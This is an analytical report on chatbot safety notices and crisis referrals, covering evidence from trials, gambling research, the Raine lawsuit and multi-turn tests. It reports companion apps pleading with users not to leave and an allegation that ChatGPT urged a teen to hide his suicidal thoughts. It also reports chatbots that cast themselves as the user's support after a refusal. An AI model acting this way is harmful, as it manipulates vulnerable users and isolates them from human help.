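Software does not have to recognise danger before showing an AI disclosure, which avoids the main problem with counting crisis referrals. The notice appears at the start of a conversation or on a timer, so an operator can show it to every user and log each time it appears. New York requires the notice at least every three hours for all users of companion chatbots, while California requires this only for minors. As with referrals, though, a complete log would look the same whether users changed their behaviour or dismissed the notices.

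A notice could protect users from four different harms, and each depends on a different sequence of events.

| Harm | How a notice could help | Where this can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deception about identity | A user who believed a person was writing learns otherwise | The user already knew, or skips the notice |
| Misplaced trust in advice | The user doubts the advice and checks it elsewhere | The user trusts machines, or doubts them in general but believes this answer |
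| Emotional dependence | The user sees that the relationship is one-sided and turns to people | The user is attached anyway, or has nobody to turn to |
| Overlong use | The interruption makes the user notice the time and stop | The user dismisses it, or the chatbot asks the user to stay |

Dana, the invented user from earlier, has always known that her companion is software, so the notice can help her only if being reminded of this changes what she does.

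### Users who do not know

People can easily mistake a chatbot for a person if nobody tells them. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had German university students exchange answers to a series of questions with an unseen partner for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers came either from real students or from a language model playing invented students. In the first of two studies, the researchers told all 359 recruits that the partner was human, and excluded only six for doubting that the conversation was live. The model, PaLM 2, is now several generations old.

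The second study tested the label itself on 334 students, using only personal questions. Students who believed their partner was an AI rated their closeness to it at 3.72 on a nine-point scale, against 4.17 for those who believed it was human, a small gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Closeness still rose by 1.03 points during the conversation under the AI label, and by 1.21 under the human label. More than half of the final gap must therefore have existed before the personal questions began, so the label seems to have lowered initial closeness more than it slowed its growth.

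The experiment compared the effects of believing that a stranger was a person and believing that it was a machine. It estimates the effect of a first disclosure on someone who would otherwise be fooled, but it did not test reminders. It also excluded people with mental health problems, who may respond differently.

Probably few adult users think they are talking to a human. The research institute Data & Society spent more than a year studying people who use chatbots for emotional support, and *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) reports that they generally knew they were not. Almost all participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) regarded a chatbot's empathy as a programmed simulation. But Karen Shen, who studies compulsive chatbot use at the University of British Columbia, says in UBC's *Are you addicted to your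 AI chatbot?* that some users do not know the chatbots aren't real. Interviews could easily miss those users, since someone who thinks a chatbot is a person is unlikely to volunteer for a study of chatbot users.

### Trust in a machine's advice

Telling readers that a machine wrote something does not necessarily make them doubt it. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this with 1,223 people. In the first, most of the 603 participants read a one-sided case for trickle-down economics written by ChatGPT. They relied on its claims about equally whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human author. Adding ChatGPT's disclaimer that it can make mistakes also made no significant difference.

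A third group first read a 174-word explanation of why AI systems produce biased or false text. Their general trust in AI-generated information fell slightly, but they relied on the article about as much as before. In the second experiment, correcting the article's claims reduced its influence, and combining the correction with the explanation removed it. A notice about the source therefore did much less than a correction of specific claims. Participants judged only one article, on a subject where few people hold firm views, so the result may not apply to medical advice from an AI companion someone has used for months.

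More specific warnings have had larger effects. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface exposed an AI agent's manipulative tactics while the agent gave advice. Participants who saw this intended to rely on the advice 0.52 standard deviations less and rated the agent 0.85 standard deviations less ethical. Their intentions changed less than their opinion of the agent, and intentions are weaker evidence than actual decisions.

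In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of notices inside real conversations. They built a browser extension that uses a second AI model to check each reply from ChatGPT or Claude and flag problems such as overconfidence, flattery or pretending to have feelings. Forty-five heavy users installed it for two weeks. The extension hid its flags in the first week and showed them in the second, when it flagged 44% of replies.

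Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the tool had made them more aware of potential harms. Straight after a flagged reply, they asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot in 8.7% of cases when the flag was hidden and 10.8% when it was visible, a difference that could be due to chance. They reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often in the second week, and one said the tool made them "feel more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". A chatbot operator that surveyed its users about awareness could therefore report a 98% success rate when their conversations had barely changed.

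The study was small and had no separate control group, so it could have missed a real effect on behaviour. Participants also earned up to $40 for rating the flags, so they were probably more attentive than ordinary users would be. Warnings about human-like behaviour, the flags closest to an AI disclosure, were the least popular of the common types. Participants found 42% of them helpful, compared with 80% of warnings about overconfidence.

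Operators may also have a commercial reason to make the notice easy to forget. In the rating study *CompanionSim* (2026), a chatbot's statements about being an AI made it less likeable and lowered users' cognitive trust (confidence in its competence).

### The case against repeated reminders

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media at Michigan State University, published an opinion paper in February 2026 on reminding users that they are talking to a chatbot. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, but think it is a mistake to expect them to do much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. Their argument has four steps, each with less evidence than the one before.

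1. **Users already know, and become attached anyway.** Several studies support this, and Kleinert's students grew closer to a partner they believed was an AI. It is good evidence that knowledge alone does not prevent attachment. It is weaker evidence about reminders, because a person can know something and still benefit from a prompt to think about it, as smokers may with a warning on the packet.
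2. **Reminders may encourage users to confide, which deepens attachment.** People often tell a chatbot secrets because it will not judge them or gossip, and decades of research link confiding to closeness. The untested part is that repeating a known fact would make anyone confide more. Participants in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) differed on this. Some preferred to confide in a clearly non-human agent, and others in one that seemed to have real feelings. Kleinert's students wrote shorter answers when they believed their partner was an AI, which points the other way, though they had no secrets to protect from a stranger.
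3. **Reminders may distress isolated users.** Researchers have described a "bittersweet paradox", in which users get comfort from a chatbot and feel sad that it is not human. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about venting to an AI for want of anyone else. This sadness is real, but she felt it without a mandatory notice, and nobody has measured how much a notice adds.
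4. **Reminders may increase the risk of suicide.** If the companion is unreachable in this world, a vulnerable user might think of leaving it to join the chatbot. Campos-Castillo points to the final message of one young person who died, and to a phrase about moving to another reality that two teenagers had written in their notebooks. She told Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, that it is unclear whether such ideas led to the risky chatbot use or both came from other troubles. A few cases can justify looking for this danger, but they cannot show that reminders cause it.

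The first step alone undermines the usual case for the laws, which assumes that users become attached because they forget they are talking to a machine. The other three steps concern harm, and the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

A month later, Oduro of Data & Society agreed that telling people what they already know is not the most effective approach, but made a different recommendation. She wants regular notices with better content, covering the chatbot's limitations, the risks to mental health and the signs of dependence. Such a notice might tell Dana something she had not considered, for example that cancelling plans in order to talk to a companion is a warning sign.

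The two proposals conflict on timing. Oduro wants disclosures during emotionally heavy exchanges, while Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suspect that reminders hurt most at those moments and want research on when to pause them. Both could be partly right, because they have different messages in mind. "I am not human" gives a lonely person nothing to do next, whereas a notice about dependence could suggest calling a friend. An experiment to test this would have to vary the wording and the timing separately.

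Shen and her colleagues also suggest reminders within the chat as a better design, but their study did not test them. They examined 334 Reddit posts by people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots or feared they might be. The posts support their account of what compulsive use is like, including anxiety on trying to quit and damage to work and relationships. One of the three main patterns in the posts was endless information-seeking, and people with that pattern have no illusion about a relationship that a reminder could correct. Among emotionally attached users, building relationships with people helped most.

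### What the longer trials measured

No published experiment appears to have tested periodic "not human" reminders over weeks of companion use. Two longer trials help show what such an experiment would have to measure.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat daily with Replika or to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that in this study of 183 people over 21 days, Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Users who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. If that perception caused the effects, a reminder that weakened it would reduce them, including any that were beneficial. The researchers did not randomise how human the chatbot seemed, so the link may only mean that people hoping for company were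 more likely both to see it as human-like and to report larger effects.

In a larger trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to a type of conversation. They did not test reminders or include a group without a chatbot. In a revised version of the paper, the assigned conditions had no significant effect. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started.

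The link between heavier use and worse outcomes is weaker evidence for interrupting heavy users than it is often taken to be, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Someone whose month was going badly may have talked to it more for that reason. If so, shortening the conversations would not make them less lonely. Use was also modest, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and the highest personal average was under 28 minutes. A reminder that appears after three hours would rarely, if ever, have reached any of the participants, so the best-known study of heavy use gives little support to the three-hour rule.

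### What pop-up messages changed in gambling

Gambling companies have interrupted players with on-screen messages for years, and researchers have compared what players did with and without them. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 studies. On average, the messages changed behaviour, such as the amount staked or the number of games played, by about half a standard deviation. The results varied widely, and most of the studies took place in laboratories.

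An average like this can give a misleading picture of how many people respond. One real gambling site introduced a message telling players that they had just played 1,000 slot games. Afterwards, 45 of 4,205 sessions ended at that point, compared with 5 of 4,220 before. The share of sessions that ended there rose about ninefold, and the study was one of five with an effect larger than one standard deviation, even though about 99% of sessions continued past the message.

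The site later tried a longer message, which added that few people play so many games, that the odds do not improve with time and that a break often helps. Players ended 169 of 11,878 sessions (1.4%) after seeing it, about twice the rate with the plain version (75 of 11,232, or 0.7%), but nearly all still kept playing.

Messages about the player's own behaviour worked best. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment in which 59 students set a spending limit before playing a simulated slot machine. About 90% of those who got a pop-up saying they had reached their limit kept to it, compared with 43% of those who got no pop-up. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* cites earlier trials in which questions such as "Do you know how long you have been playing?" had more effect than purely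 informative messages.

Generic warnings have a poorer record. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* reviewed nine studies of them, with mixed results. Several studies found no effect, and in one, gambling increased. In another, warnings restrained players who were winning but not those who were losing. This is discouraging for chatbots if it means that people in a bad state are the hardest to interrupt.

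Longer interruptions seem to do more than short ones, and a notice that disappears with one tap barely interrupts users. The Norwegian gambling operator Norsk Tipping made players take a 90-second break after an hour of continuous play. In a month-long experiment described in *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, it randomly gave some players breaks of five or 15 minutes instead. Players who had the 15-minute break then stayed away for disproportionately longer.

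Very little is known about how long these effects last. Only two of the 18 studies that Bjørseth and colleagues combined followed players afterwards, one for a week and the other for two weeks. Hardly any of the studies involved problem gamblers, the people regulators most want to reach. Nobody has established whether players stop noticing a message they have seen many times. Mark Griffiths, who co-wrote the review, also co-wrote two of the studies on real sites and has consulted for gambling companies.

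The gambling results suggest treating the AI disclosures and break reminders in the chatbot laws differently. An AI disclosure resembles the generic warnings, since it repeats a general fact. A break reminder could resemble the more successful messages if it gave Dana information about herself, such as that she has been talking for three hours, it is two in the morning and she had planned to stop at midnight. It would also need to come earlier. New Zealand requires gambling machines to interrupt players at least every 30 minutes.

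Unlike a slot machine, however, a companion app can send messages urging the user to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found apps that answered a goodbye with messages such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" If Dana's companion sent that message just after a break reminder, the log would still show that the reminder was delivered on time.

### Disclosure as a matter of honesty

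Supporters of disclosure can reply that much of this evidence is irrelevant because people are entitled to know whether they are talking to a person, just as patients are entitled to know their diagnosis even when no treatment exists. Many of the laws are meant to protect that entitlement. In *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, Frei and Sparzynski (2025) say that disclosure rules in American states and the European Union aim primarily at deception and impersonation.

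The reply is right about the first notice. Kleinert's experiment shows how easily people can believe an AI is human. A student who confided in an invented classmate was wronged, even if the conversation helped her. No evidence about loneliness or session length would make that deception acceptable.

Honesty is a much weaker reason for repeated reminders than for the first notice. A user who knows she is talking to a machine is not deceived between reminders, and if they upset her, the operator can respect her right to know by answering truthfully whenever she asks. Utah already requires this of mental health chatbots. By the same reasoning, several laws exempt chatbots that are obviously machines. Frei and Sparzynski point out that these exemptions can therefore remove the duty to disclose for users of companion chatbots, who face some of the greatest emotional risks.

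An honesty standard would also be stricter than the notice laws about everything else the chatbot writes. A companion that claims to need its user misleads her about its feelings, even if she saw a notice an hour earlier that it was a machine. A proposed North Carolina law, SB 624, comes closer to this standard because it would make companions disclose that they are statistical models without emotions or preferences. Anyone who defends notices on grounds of honesty should stop presenting them as protection from dependence, because giving users a false impression of safety is also deceptive.

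### What a log of notices proves

If a log records a notice as delivered, the rule ran and the notice probably reached the screen. Finding out whether the user noticed, understood or acted on it requires other measurements.

| Gap | Measurement that would close it |
|---|---|
| Did the user notice it? | Ask a random sample of users a few minutes later what the message was about |
| Did the user understand it? | Ask them to explain in their own words what the companion is and cannot do |
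| Did the user act on it? | Randomly vary the notice and compare total use over the following days |
| Did harm fall? | Compare dependence, loneliness and distress between the same groups after several weeks |

An operator relying on the honesty argument needs only the first two measurements. These are cheap, and the usability testing that Adam's Law calls for could include both questions. If the operator claims to protect users, it also needs the last two. Total use matters more than session length because a user who closes the app at a reminder may open it again ten minutes later.

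The law allows such an experiment. California requires the three-hourly reminder only for minors, so an operator there could randomly choose which adults receive it, provided they know they are using an AI. Where a state requires the reminder for everyone, the operator could vary its wording or show it more often than required. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation on a loneliness scale, the experiment would need about 1,570 people in each group.

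Researchers would need more people than that to study isolated users separately, which is necessary given Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument. Suppose reminders improved the mood of 95% of users by 0.05 standard deviations and worsened that of the most isolated 5% by 0.5. Average mood would still improve slightly, and an operator that published only the average could truthfully report that its reminders helped.

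## What happens after a crisis message is sent

Dana, the invented user, only has to read an AI disclosure to learn that she is talking to an AI, but a crisis referral protects her only if she contacts somebody and that person helps. Safety logs rarely record either step, and both are at issue in the best-known lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine died in April 2025, aged sixteen. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) describes how heavily they rely on OpenAI's own records. They allege that the company's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. They also allege that the flags rose from two or three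 a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI did not intervene effectively.

OpenAI's lawyers answered the complaint in November, writing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times" and had not caused his death, according to Insurance Journal. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint used selective portions of his chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

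The table sets each side's claims against the six links from a risky conversation to an averted harm.

| Link | The family's allegations | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risky conversation | Adam mentioned suicide 213 times | He had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT |
| 2. Detection | 377 flagged messages | The complaint takes chats out of context |
| 3. Response | Crisis resources sometimes, but often not | More than 100 referrals |
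| 4. User notices | No figure | No figure |
| 5. User acts | ChatGPT urged him to hide his thoughts from his family | He told ChatGPT that he had asked people for help and they had ignored him |
| 6. Harm averted | ChatGPT's design led to his death | ChatGPT did not cause his death |

The counts of flags and referrals can both be right. If each of 100 referrals had responded to a different flagged message, 277 flagged messages would have received no referral. That would fit the family's allegation, reported by Fortune (2025), that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often failed to. But about half the flags had a confidence of 50% or less, so some may have been false. The system may also have missed the most important sign. The family alleges that it scored a photograph Adam uploaded on the day he died at 0% for self-harm risk.

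The main dispute concerns the last two links. If OpenAI's account is right, Adam had already turned to people he trusted, as ChatGPT advised in many of its referrals, and it had not worked. This may support OpenAI's argument that the causes lay elsewhere, but it also means that ChatGPT had been told its advice was failing. If the family's account is right, ChatGPT sometimes directed Adam towards other people and sometimes away from them. A referral count would include only the messages directing him towards help.

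No court has yet decided which account is correct. The California Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

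A central question in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would put it outside strict product liability. The answer matters because the referral log is a more useful defence against negligence than against strict liability. The 100 referrals are some evidence that the company took reasonable care, which is the test for negligence, but under strict liability a company's efforts do not excuse a defect in its product.

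### A hundred referrals to one person

Many referrals to one user can be evidence of effort. Someone who is suicidal for months will set off a working trigger many times, and a chatbot that keeps recommending help does better in that respect than one that stops.

Each referral that changes nothing makes it less likely that the next one will work. In an invented example, half of all users have a 10% chance of acting on each referral, and the other half never act on one. For a new user, the chance that a referral works is 5%. After 20 failed referrals, the chance that the user is in the responsive half falls from 50% to 11%, and the chance that the next referral works falls to about 1%. After 50, that chance is about 0.05%. An operator often cannot see whether a referral worked, but it can see that a user keeps returning in the same distress or writes that nobody listened.

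The number of referrals does not show whether the operator protected the user. An investigator would learn more by checking whether the chatbot changed its response when referrals failed. It might ask why the user had not called, suggest a different source of help or pass the conversation to a person. Oregon's requirement of "additional intervention" suggests a similar approach.

### How many people follow a referral

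The most direct figures come from search engines and helpline websites. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 American campaign that showed an advertisement for the national suicide hotline to people searching for suicide-related terms. Google displayed the advertisement 16,505 times. People clicked it 664 times, and 101 calls to the hotline followed, a rate of 0.61% per display.

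That rate probably understates how many people in danger will accept help. Some of the searchers were not suicidal, and others may have already called the hotline number that Google shows in a banner above some searches. A low rate can also matter when the audience is very large. The paper cites reports that such banners sometimes raised calls to the hotline by 10%.

In a second campaign, in Australia, people who searched in explicitly suicidal terms, the group that most needed the link, clicked on 3.5% of the advertisements they saw, compared with 6.3% for people searching for help. Onie and colleagues also mention eye-tracking research in which people tended to overlook anything on a page that looked like a banner. Anthropic uses a banner for crisis referrals in Claude.

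In the Netherlands, about 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the national helpline's website. Around 70% score above the threshold for severe thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tested whether a better message would help. They recruited 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts and little wish to contact the helpline, and asked each person why they were reluctant. Half then received the usual advice. The others received a short message that addressed their reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help.

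The tailored message made no significant difference to how many people used the helpline link. Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who received the tailored message used the link, compared with 35.7% of those who received the usual advice. The tailored group said they were more likely to make contact later, by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale.

An earlier trial of a similar automated message, in the mental health app Koko, had a better result. Jaroszewski and colleagues reported in 2019 that users who received the message were 23% more likely to say a few hours later that they had used a crisis service. The trial relied on users' own reports, while the Dutch researchers recorded clicks, so the two results are not directly comparable.

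In the Dutch trial, about a third of these reluctant participants used the link whichever text they read, while fewer than 10% of ordinary test-takers reach the contact page. Even if everyone who dropped out had left without clicking, the figure would be above 20%. The trial was not designed to explain this difference, which could be due to the participants having volunteered for a study. But both groups had also just answered a question about what was stopping them, and the final screen offered only two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". Making people choose may increase use of the link more than improving the text does, and an operator could easily test this.

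No single uptake rate from these studies can safely be applied to a chatbot. For 10,000 users shown a referral, the American search campaign's rate would mean 61 calls, and the Dutch trial's rate would mean more than 3,000 clicks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main releases on crisis responses do not include the number of users who contact the recommended services. Total demand for crisis lines has also had little study. In *Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, Purtle, Mauri and colleagues (2025) note that few researchers had measured use of 988 before them, which makes it harder to tell whether chatbots are sending it more callers.

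### Whether a crisis line helps those who reach it

People who call a crisis line usually feel better afterwards. The 2016 review *Mental Health Smartphone Apps* cites research in which suicidal callers became significantly less suicidal and less hopeless. But regression to the mean could explain some of this improvement, since people tend to call when they feel worst.

A study by Gould and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They monitored 1,507 calls to the American lifeline as its centres adopted a counsellor training programme in random order. Callers were more likely to feel less depressed and less suicidal by the end of a call if their counsellor had completed the training. Since the training made a difference, the improvement cannot be due only to the crisis passing. The study did not measure what callers did in the following months.

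*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of 24 studies, includes one in which 44% of callers whom a crisis line had referred to mental health care went on to use it. Callers with health insurance and those already in treatment were more likely to do so. The callers had just spoken to a trained counsellor, so an automated message is unlikely to get a much larger share of people into care.

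The evidence on deaths is thinner. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* finds "some evidence" that crisis lines prevent suicide and leaves the effect of states' 988 policies on death rates to future research. Such effects are hard to study because many helplines are anonymous and researchers can't ethically deny suicidal people access to one to create a comparison group. It is reasonable to refer users to crisis lines on this evidence, but not to estimate lives saved from the number of referrals.

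### What testers found after the first reply

Most early tests of chatbots scored a single reply to a single message. Current chatbots do well on such tests when the message is explicit. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, run in September 2026. The chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of them they did so in the first reply.

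The researchers then tested what happened if the user said no. Their script worked in three stages.

1. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act that day.
2. The user turned down each recommendation, for example by saying "I'd rather keep talking to you". This continued until the chatbot stopped recommending outside help or had received ten refusals.
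3. The user changed the subject to medieval history for ten messages, to see whether the chatbot would return to the matter.

The chatbots now behaved very differently from one another. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01. Eight of the 17 stopped recommending it after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. The table shows six of them.

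| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Returned to it after the change of subject | Replies to refusals that asked about the user's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 79% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 83% | 97% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 34% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 1% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 76% | 100% |

Persistence alone is a poor measure of quality. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated its recommendation to seek outside help but rarely asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety every time but almost never mentioned outside help again until the subject changed. Nepal and colleagues point out that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. A user who hears the same advice eleven times may feel dismissed.

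Two of their results are more worrying. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which is the opposite of what suicide-prevention training teaches volunteers to do. Chatbots also asked what was stopping the user from seeking help in only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged them to seek it. Asking this is not technically difficult. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that addresses such barriers with simple if-then rules.

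In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one persisted less. Average persistence across OpenAI's two lines fell by about half. The drop may be deliberate, since some clinicians have argued that safety training makes chatbots insert crisis resources where they do not belong. The study could not establish whether it was.

The same results show that a referral count reveals little. If an operator counted every recommendation made before the subject changed, 150 of these conversations would produce about 1,640 referrals with Gemini 3.7 Flash and about 150 with Claude Opus 5.5, even though the users and their distress would be identical.

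The test was limited because the user repeated fixed phrases, whereas a real person might explain a refusal or relent. The researchers also reached the models through a programming interface, without the added safeguards of consumer apps, such as Claude's crisis banner, so the study is better evidence about the models than about everything a user would see.

AI models still respond less reliably to indirect crisis messages than to explicit ones. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites a test in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit suicidal statements and 51.9% of implicit ones. In another test, GPT-5 acknowledged the risk in 41.7% of its responses to culturally specific signs of suicidal intent. The older GPT-4o did so in 8.3%, so newer models are improving from a low level.

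Whether chatbots get worse as a conversation goes on depends on what the user writes. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test with simulated teenagers, cites work suggesting that models detect suicidal thoughts less accurately later in a conversation. But the safeguarding paper describes a study in which models became more likely to acknowledge the risk after a user had disclosed it several times, although 14% of responses still encouraged the user to continue the conversation. These findings are compatible because a single worrying remark among hundreds of ordinary ones is easier to miss than repeated disclosures.

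*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safety on the first turn did not reliably predict behaviour in long conversations. Its simulated users were trying to break the safeguards, so its failure rates would not apply to someone like Dana. But the general finding matches Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.1. It is also relevant to the Raine case, because the family alleges that OpenAI tested ChatGPT's safety almost entirely with isolated prompts.

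### Stronger responses than a message

Families have begun to argue that a chatbot should do more than recommend help. Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, months after OpenAI announced new safeguards in response to the Raine lawsuit. His family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to The San Francisco Focal. Chatbots have no responsibility to intervene when a user is at high risk. Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor and professor of public health at Brown University, told Fortune (2025) that he does have this responsibility to his patients, even if it means temporarily restricting their liberty.

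**Direct connection to a crisis line.** A chatbot could open a chat with a human counsellor in the same window, so that Dana would not have to dial a number and start again with a stranger. The Dutch trial gives some reason to expect that an easy, prominent option would increase contact, but it did not test this kind of connection. Capacity could be a serious obstacle. Roughly 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week may show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If a tenth of them accepted a connection, crisis lines worldwide would receive 135,000 extra contacts a week. The Dutch helpline had about 151,000 conversations in all of 2022. False alarms would also take up counsellors' time, though users flagged by mistake could decline the connection if their agreement were required.

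OpenAI already sends notices to a parent or another trusted person. In February 2026 it described families' engagement with its parental controls as encouraging but gave no figures. A notice has a great advantage over a referral because it does not depend on the person in crisis to act. Adam Raine's case shows why this matters on either side's account. If he had hidden his thoughts from his parents, they would have learned of them from a notice, and if he had asked for help without people understanding how serious it was, a notice might have carried more weight than his own words.

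The operator must decide how sure it needs to be before it notifies a user's family. When risky conversations are rare, most flags can be false, so a loose threshold would alarm many families for nothing. A strict threshold is less dangerous for a user whose crisis lasts for months, because there are more chances for a message to meet it. Only 23 of the 377 alleged flags in Adam's case exceeded 90% confidence, but a single notice could have been enough. A strict threshold still misses users who give only one faint sign, and it may identify others late.

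Users may also stop confiding. In the Dutch trial, 11% of participants said they avoided the helpline because they feared people would find out, even though it was anonymous. Teenagers who know that a chatbot may alert their parents could move to another app or replace explicit statements with implicit ones, which models handle worst. Some have good reason to fear a parent's reaction. How many users would respond this way is an empirical question, and an operator that introduced notices without tracking it might mistake fewer flags for lower risk.

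A trained human reviewer can read a whole conversation, recognise when a user is writing a novel and notice that earlier referrals have failed. This reduces false alarms, but it delays any notice and lets strangers read private messages. Review also helps only if someone acts on the reviewer's judgement. Lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended referring the attacker's account to the authorities and that officials responsible for public relations overrode the recommendation. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this. The case concerns violence against others, but a review team for suicidal users would face the same problem if it could only recommend action.

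**Ending or redirecting the conversation.** The Raine family alleges that OpenAI had technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Blocking can mean refusing a request or ending the whole conversation. Refusing to provide information that would help somebody hurt themselves does little harm to a suicidal user, and the chatbot can keep talking. Ending the conversation is riskier because it may leave a person alone at the worst moment, feeling that even a chatbot has rejected them. Mehrotra warned against a rule that would stop chatbots from answering any message containing the word "suicide".

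Ending conversations would also make an operator's records look better. The log would show a quick referral with no bad replies or further flags after it, because the chatbot and the user could no longer exchange messages.

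## Who writes the record and who checks it

A log can mislead even if every line is accurate, for example when the chatbot cut the conversation short. A log may also be wrong because someone left out entries, edited them after a complaint, or changed what counts as a referral. The operator has an interest in what the log shows, and it usually writes the log, stores it and pays whoever checks it.

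### What makes a log reliable

Auditors depend on the records a company keeps and lets them see. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists access to system logs among the conditions for an independent audit, and poor logging among the main organisational obstacles.

A reliable safety log starts with automatic recording. The software that displays a referral also writes the entry, so nobody can forget it or leave it out.

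The log should also be complete. An operator can number every conversation when it begins, including those where no trigger fires. If the log then jumps from 4,811 to 4,813, an auditor knows an entry is missing. The auditor could also find signs of conversations that never received a number by comparing the total with a count the company keeps for another purpose, such as paying for computing time. A complete list also lets an auditor draw a fair sample of unflagged conversations and look for missed cases.

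Definitions have to stay fixed, or the log has to show when they changed. An operator that counts one referral per message this year and one per conversation next year will report fewer referrals even if nothing else changes. If each entry included the version of the trigger, its threshold and the counting rule, a reader could tell a change in users from a change in software.

The entries must also be kept until somebody needs them, because a family may learn only months after a death what a child wrote to a chatbot. Adam's Law, California's second chatbot statute, requires operators to keep records for at least three years of a child's conversations that indicate self-harm. But according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the duty starts only when the operator has warned a parent of an imminent threat or knows that the child's conversations led to death or serious self-harm. If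 the operator missed the danger and nobody told it about the harm, this rule does not stop it from deleting the conversation.

To show that nobody has edited the entries, an operator can link them in a hash chain. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and changing even one letter of the text produces a completely different string. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

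hash of entry *n* = *H*(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Suppose entry 500 records that a user, Dana, saw no referral. If an employee later changes the entry to record that she did, its hash and every later hash will no longer match. An employee who controls the whole log could recalculate all these hashes, so the operator needs to give the latest hash to an outsider, perhaps once a day. The outsider cannot use it to read anyone's conversation.

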